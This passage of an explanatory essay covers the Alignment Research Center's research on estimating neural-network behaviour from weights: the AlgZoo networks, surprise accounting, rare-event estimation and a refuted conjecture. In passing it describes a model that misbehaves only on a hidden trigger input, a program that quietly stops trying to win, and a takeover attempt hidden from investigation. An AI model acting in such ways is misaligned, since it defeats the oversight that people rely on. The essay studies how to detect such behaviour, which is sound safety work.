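As a simplified example, suppose ten neurons in a layer each output 1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has set their weights so that the ten outputs always multiply to 1 but any nine of them are independent. All cumulants that involve at most nine of these neurons are then the same as if all ten were independent. If a later neuron is active only when the product is −1, it is never active, but an estimator that keeps only low-order cumulants would estimate that it is active half the time. Sampling would reveal the error within a few runs.

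A layer of 256 neurons contains about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, too many for an estimator to track. But it could easily track one group if that group were specified, which takes only 80 bits. ARC calls such information advice and hopes to produce it by monitoring training and detecting structure as it enters the weights.

Monitoring training may also avoid the cryptographic limit on finding structure. In the version of the matching sampling principle that covers training, the explaining algorithm receives the same random numbers as the training algorithm, so it can follow every step that created the structure.

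Training might try many random settings of the weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. Nothing in the weights then explains the high average, so the estimator has to take it from the advice without verifying it. ARC accepts this because the accuracy guarantee would hold on average over the randomness of training. ARC's formulation would allow an estimator that could verify its advice more time, by a factor of the size of the weights, but ARC doesn't expect such an estimator to be feasible in practice.

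Another idea is to use a compressed description of the weights as advice. The description might specify a structured distribution from which the actual weights look like a random draw, so that a method for random networks could handle the remaining randomness. ARC concedes that this doesn't quite work as stated, because a model could start by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The useful structure might then be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

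### A trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer and a single output neuron. The first layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the second layer's. The estimator has to match sampling for every choice of second-layer weights, on average over the random first layer. Some choices make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones, so ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here.

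ARC instead writes the output neuron's weighted sum as a polynomial in the inputs. For a single Gaussian input x, a simple case is

f(x) = a·x + b·(x² − 1)

This has a mean of 0, a variance of a² + 2b² and a third cumulant of 6a²b + 8b³. Anyone who knows a and b can calculate them without running the network. With more inputs, the coefficients fill tables, and each cumulant becomes an infinite sum of products of these tables. For 100 inputs, the table for third-degree terms has a million entries.

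The tables serve as the advice. They fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of runs sampling would use, and ARC believes that software can learn them during training. The remaining problem is to approximate the infinite sum. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. If the layer is large but not enormous, the estimator needs a way to identify products that contribute almost nothing. ARC had only partial results on this when it described the work in 2025.

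Even a complete solution would cover only the narrow case of one trained layer and Gaussian inputs. Much of ARC's published work in 2026 concerned problems without trained weights. ARC says this of its May results on random products, and its public contest also uses random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second-phase networks have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. Entrants could use about 2.2 trillion FLOPs per network, enough for roughly 65,000 forward passes, and had until 17 October to submit.

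### A trained network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC published it as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large models fully, since language models can easily do the same tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

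These are recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights for every number in the list. ARC expects such reuse to make estimation much harder than it is for multilayer perceptrons, even when the weights are random. For each number x, the network updates its list of activations h, which starts at zero:

h ← max(0, A·h + b·x)

After reading the last number, the network computes a score for each position as C·h. The weights are the entries of A, b and C, so a network with d neurons that reads n numbers has d² + d + nd weights.

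By ARC's standard, explaining such a network means using its weights to derive how well it performs, measured by accuracy on random Gaussian inputs. The researchers' smallest example has two neurons and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

It is easiest to start with a version that the researchers built by hand. Its two neurons, p and q, are updated together from their old values:

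p ← max(0, q − p + x)

q ← max(0, p − q − x)

After the first number, p − q equals x₀, whether x₀ is positive or negative. After the second, p is max(0, x₁ − x₀) and q is max(0, x₀ − x₁), the same two activations as in the six-weight network for the distance between two numbers. The first position scores p − q and the second scores q − p, so the network always gives the higher score to the position of the smaller number, which is the correct answer. For the inputs 3 and 5, p ends at 2 and q at 0, so the first position scores 2 and the second −2.

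The trained network has less tidy weights. ARC first rescales its neurons, which changes none of its outputs, so that the input weights become 1 and −1. The other weights then have the same signs as in the hand-built version but different sizes. After each step, each neuron is either active or at zero. As long as this pattern stays the same, the second position's score minus the first's is

Δ = u·x₀ − v·x₁

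where u and v are positive. The possible inputs form a plane, which splits into six wedge-shaped regions with their own values of u and v. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

In four of the regions, the difference between u and v guarantees that Δ has the right sign. For example, if x₀ is positive and x₁ is much larger, then v is larger than u, so Δ must be negative. The other two regions contain the positive and negative halves of the line x₀ = x₁. There, the network would be right on all inputs only if u and v were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

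This difference slightly tilts the line where the network changes its answer. At 45°, changing a line's slope by 1/2,048 turns it by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The result is a thin wedge of wrong answers on each side of the origin. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is

2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The network can confuse 2 and 2.0005, for instance, but not 2 and 2.01. The estimate is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network.

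For this network, an estimate from trained weights clearly beats sampling. It takes only a few operations, while ARC says that sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close. Using the exact values of u and v would give the error rate to within rounding error, while sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to get within 10% of it.

### Counting surprise

An estimate can also be close by coincidence, so ARC has a second way to judge an explanation, called surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with k bits of surprise is as unlikely as correctly predicting k coin tosses. The total is the surprise in the explanation plus the surprise that remains once someone accepts it.

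Suppose the network answers 1,000 random pairs correctly. To someone who expects it to guess, this is 1,000 bits of surprise. The explanation above makes the result unsurprising, but it depends on facts about the weights that could have been otherwise:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which of u and v is larger in four regions | 4 |
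| That u and v agree to one part in 2,048 in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after that, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is at most the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. The researchers can't measure that number directly, but they consider 40 bits plausible, since training probably had to make u and v nearly equal.

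The standard penalises explanations that only list cases. Checking the regions one at a time was acceptable when there were six, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the 432-weight network in the collection stores each weight in 32 bits, its weights take up 13,824 bits, so training can't have used more bits of selection than that. Checking a million regions at one bit each would far exceed this limit and take too much computation to compete with sampling.

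### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in its weights to avoid checking every region separately. They produced two estimates of its accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and these roughly matched sampling. A single estimate could be close by chance, so they added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over the resulting networks. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure of that than they are for the ten-weight network.

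| Weights | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version | Estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Much cheaper |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly level |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | No competitive estimate |

In the largest of the three, ARC could still work out what some neurons do. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. If m₂ and m₄ are their activations, then approximately

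m₂ ← m₂ + m₄

m₄ ← max(0, x − m₂ − m₄)

For the inputs 3, 7 and 5, m₂ takes the values 0, 3 and 7, and m₄ takes the values 3, 4 and 0. Neuron 2 therefore holds the largest of the earlier numbers, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. If all the numbers so far are negative, the largest counts as zero.

Neuron 7 uses this to compute the largest number overall minus the latest number, and neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the second-latest number. After 3, 7 and 5, neuron 7 is at 2, while neuron 6 is at 0 because it leaves out the 7, which was the largest. Neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest number in the same way.

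These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten and is right 99% of the time. But this doesn't explain the trained network, which has six fewer neurons. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of its neurons to those of the hand-built network. They also haven't explained how the errors in their approximate descriptions add up. A complete explanation would have to include why the trained network fails on 4.7% of lists, and the hand-built network can't show this because it makes different mistakes.

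Sampling is hard to beat here because running the network takes so little compute. One pass takes about 5,800 FLOPs, so 10,000 runs take about 58 million and typically give the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC has posed matching sampling on this network as an open challenge, and says that doing so would be a major research breakthrough. It expects a solution to combine features like these maximums with the symmetry-based checks it used on the smaller networks, with an algorithm doing most of this instead of a person.

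Volunteers soon took up the challenge. One described four neurons quite accurately in terms of the largest number, the second-largest and how long ago the largest appeared. Another set all inputs except the two largest to zero and found that the network then made no mistakes, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause the errors. The second volunteer later described how the network's final activations encode the position of the second-largest number. ARC replied that this seemed to be getting close, but that an estimate would have to deduce such regularities from the weights instead of observing them by running the network. The volunteer then worked out which neurons are typically active at each step, which turns the computation into a sequence of linear steps, but was unsure whether ARC had asked for this.

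A commenter on *Returning to ARC* made a bolder claim, that a private tool had derived the network's accuracy exactly from its weights, and posted a summary written by an AI model. According to the summary, the derived and sampled accuracies are both 0.953019, with no difference. This agreement is a reason to doubt the claim, because sampling would need about 45 billion runs to reduce its typical error to 0.000001. An exact match is more likely if both figures come from the same sampled inputs. The summary also leaves out the comparison of error with compute that the challenge requires.

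### Rare outputs of small transformers

Before AlgZoo, ARC had tried to estimate the probability of rare events in trained language models. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often a particular unlikely token would be a small transformer's top prediction on random inputs. Importance sampling beat the methods that use a model's internals, which in turn beat plain sampling.

The methods that use internals, called activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to its final activations and calculate from it how often the rare output should occur. For example, suppose the rare token's score is on average 5 points below the highest score among the other tokens, and this gap has a standard deviation of 1. If the gap is Gaussian, the rare token scores highest about three times in 10 million. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate the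 mean and standard deviation, but the result could be badly wrong if extreme values don't follow the same distribution.

Wu and colleagues note that their later estimates of rare events in random networks share features with activation extrapolation, so the approach carried over to some extent.

Importance sampling requires someone to find the relevant inputs, a limitation that did not matter in these tests. ARC gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. No search could produce that input, but an estimator that detected the mechanism in the weights could still take it into account. ARC has not yet demonstrated such an estimator.

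### Christiano's bets

Christiano thinks ARC's plan depends mainly on two assumptions. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. The second, which he considers less than 50% likely, is that finding this explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. ARC hopes to find explanations the way training finds behaviours, by gradually adjusting numbers to reduce an error.

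He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete. These goals require finding explanations automatically and efficiently, handling models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. The 10% is much lower than his odds on the second bet alone would suggest, partly because ARC would have to do all this in time. Including other benefits, he estimates that the next few years of ARC's work might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

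Christiano also says that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. In the comments, ARC says it can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. It is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training.

Christiano's claim is weaker than P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, although one commenter called the plan a bet on that conjecture. The claim is weaker because it concerns only networks that somebody has managed to train and allows the search for an explanation to take about as much effort as the training did. The hardness results on finding circuits therefore don't refute it, but they don't make it more likely either.

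Another objection is that even with a complete account of a model's computation, we would not know which parts matter for alignment. Whether an action was helpful or manipulative can depend on what a person wanted, which is not in the weights. ARC replies that it is working for now on precisely defined quantities, and that it has ideas but no complete answer for the rest.

The same limit affects what an estimator could reveal. In ARC's example of a chess program, the estimator would never report that the program had stopped trying to win, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall in games where the program wasn't trying. Similarly, an estimator could give the probability that investigating an incident would uncover something terribly wrong, but this would miss a takeover attempt hidden too well for any investigation to find.

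A commenter also warned that greatly compressed explanations of how AI systems do things could help people build more efficient ones. That would be the other kind of speedup, a way to do the network's job with less computation. ARC's conjecture doesn't imply that this kind is possible.

### A failed shortcut

In December 2026, ARC reported a setback to a stronger version of its conjecture. If V is the variance of a network's output, sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of V/N. Adding up these errors for every possible number of runs gives

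V × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which is infinite. An estimator whose error falls slightly faster, for example in proportion to 1/(N·(ln N)²), has a finite total. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves this.

Such a result might have let the researchers replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a mathematical requirement and have AI systems search for estimators that meet it. The researchers found estimators with a finite total for several problems, including counting the solutions of random logic formulas. But about six months into the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, so the main conjecture is very likely false. ARC checked the counterexample in Lean, a language for verifying proofs.

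Hilton and colleagues consider this only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not refute. That seems fair, because the principle requires an estimator only to match sampling. Matching sampling was also an imperfect proxy for being "mechanistic", since quasi-Monte Carlo methods often manage it while still generalising from sampled runs. But the failure leaves ARC without the formal test it had hoped for.

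The project took about a year of one person's work. ARC now considers it a strategic mistake, because ARC could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. It has since shifted effort to conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.
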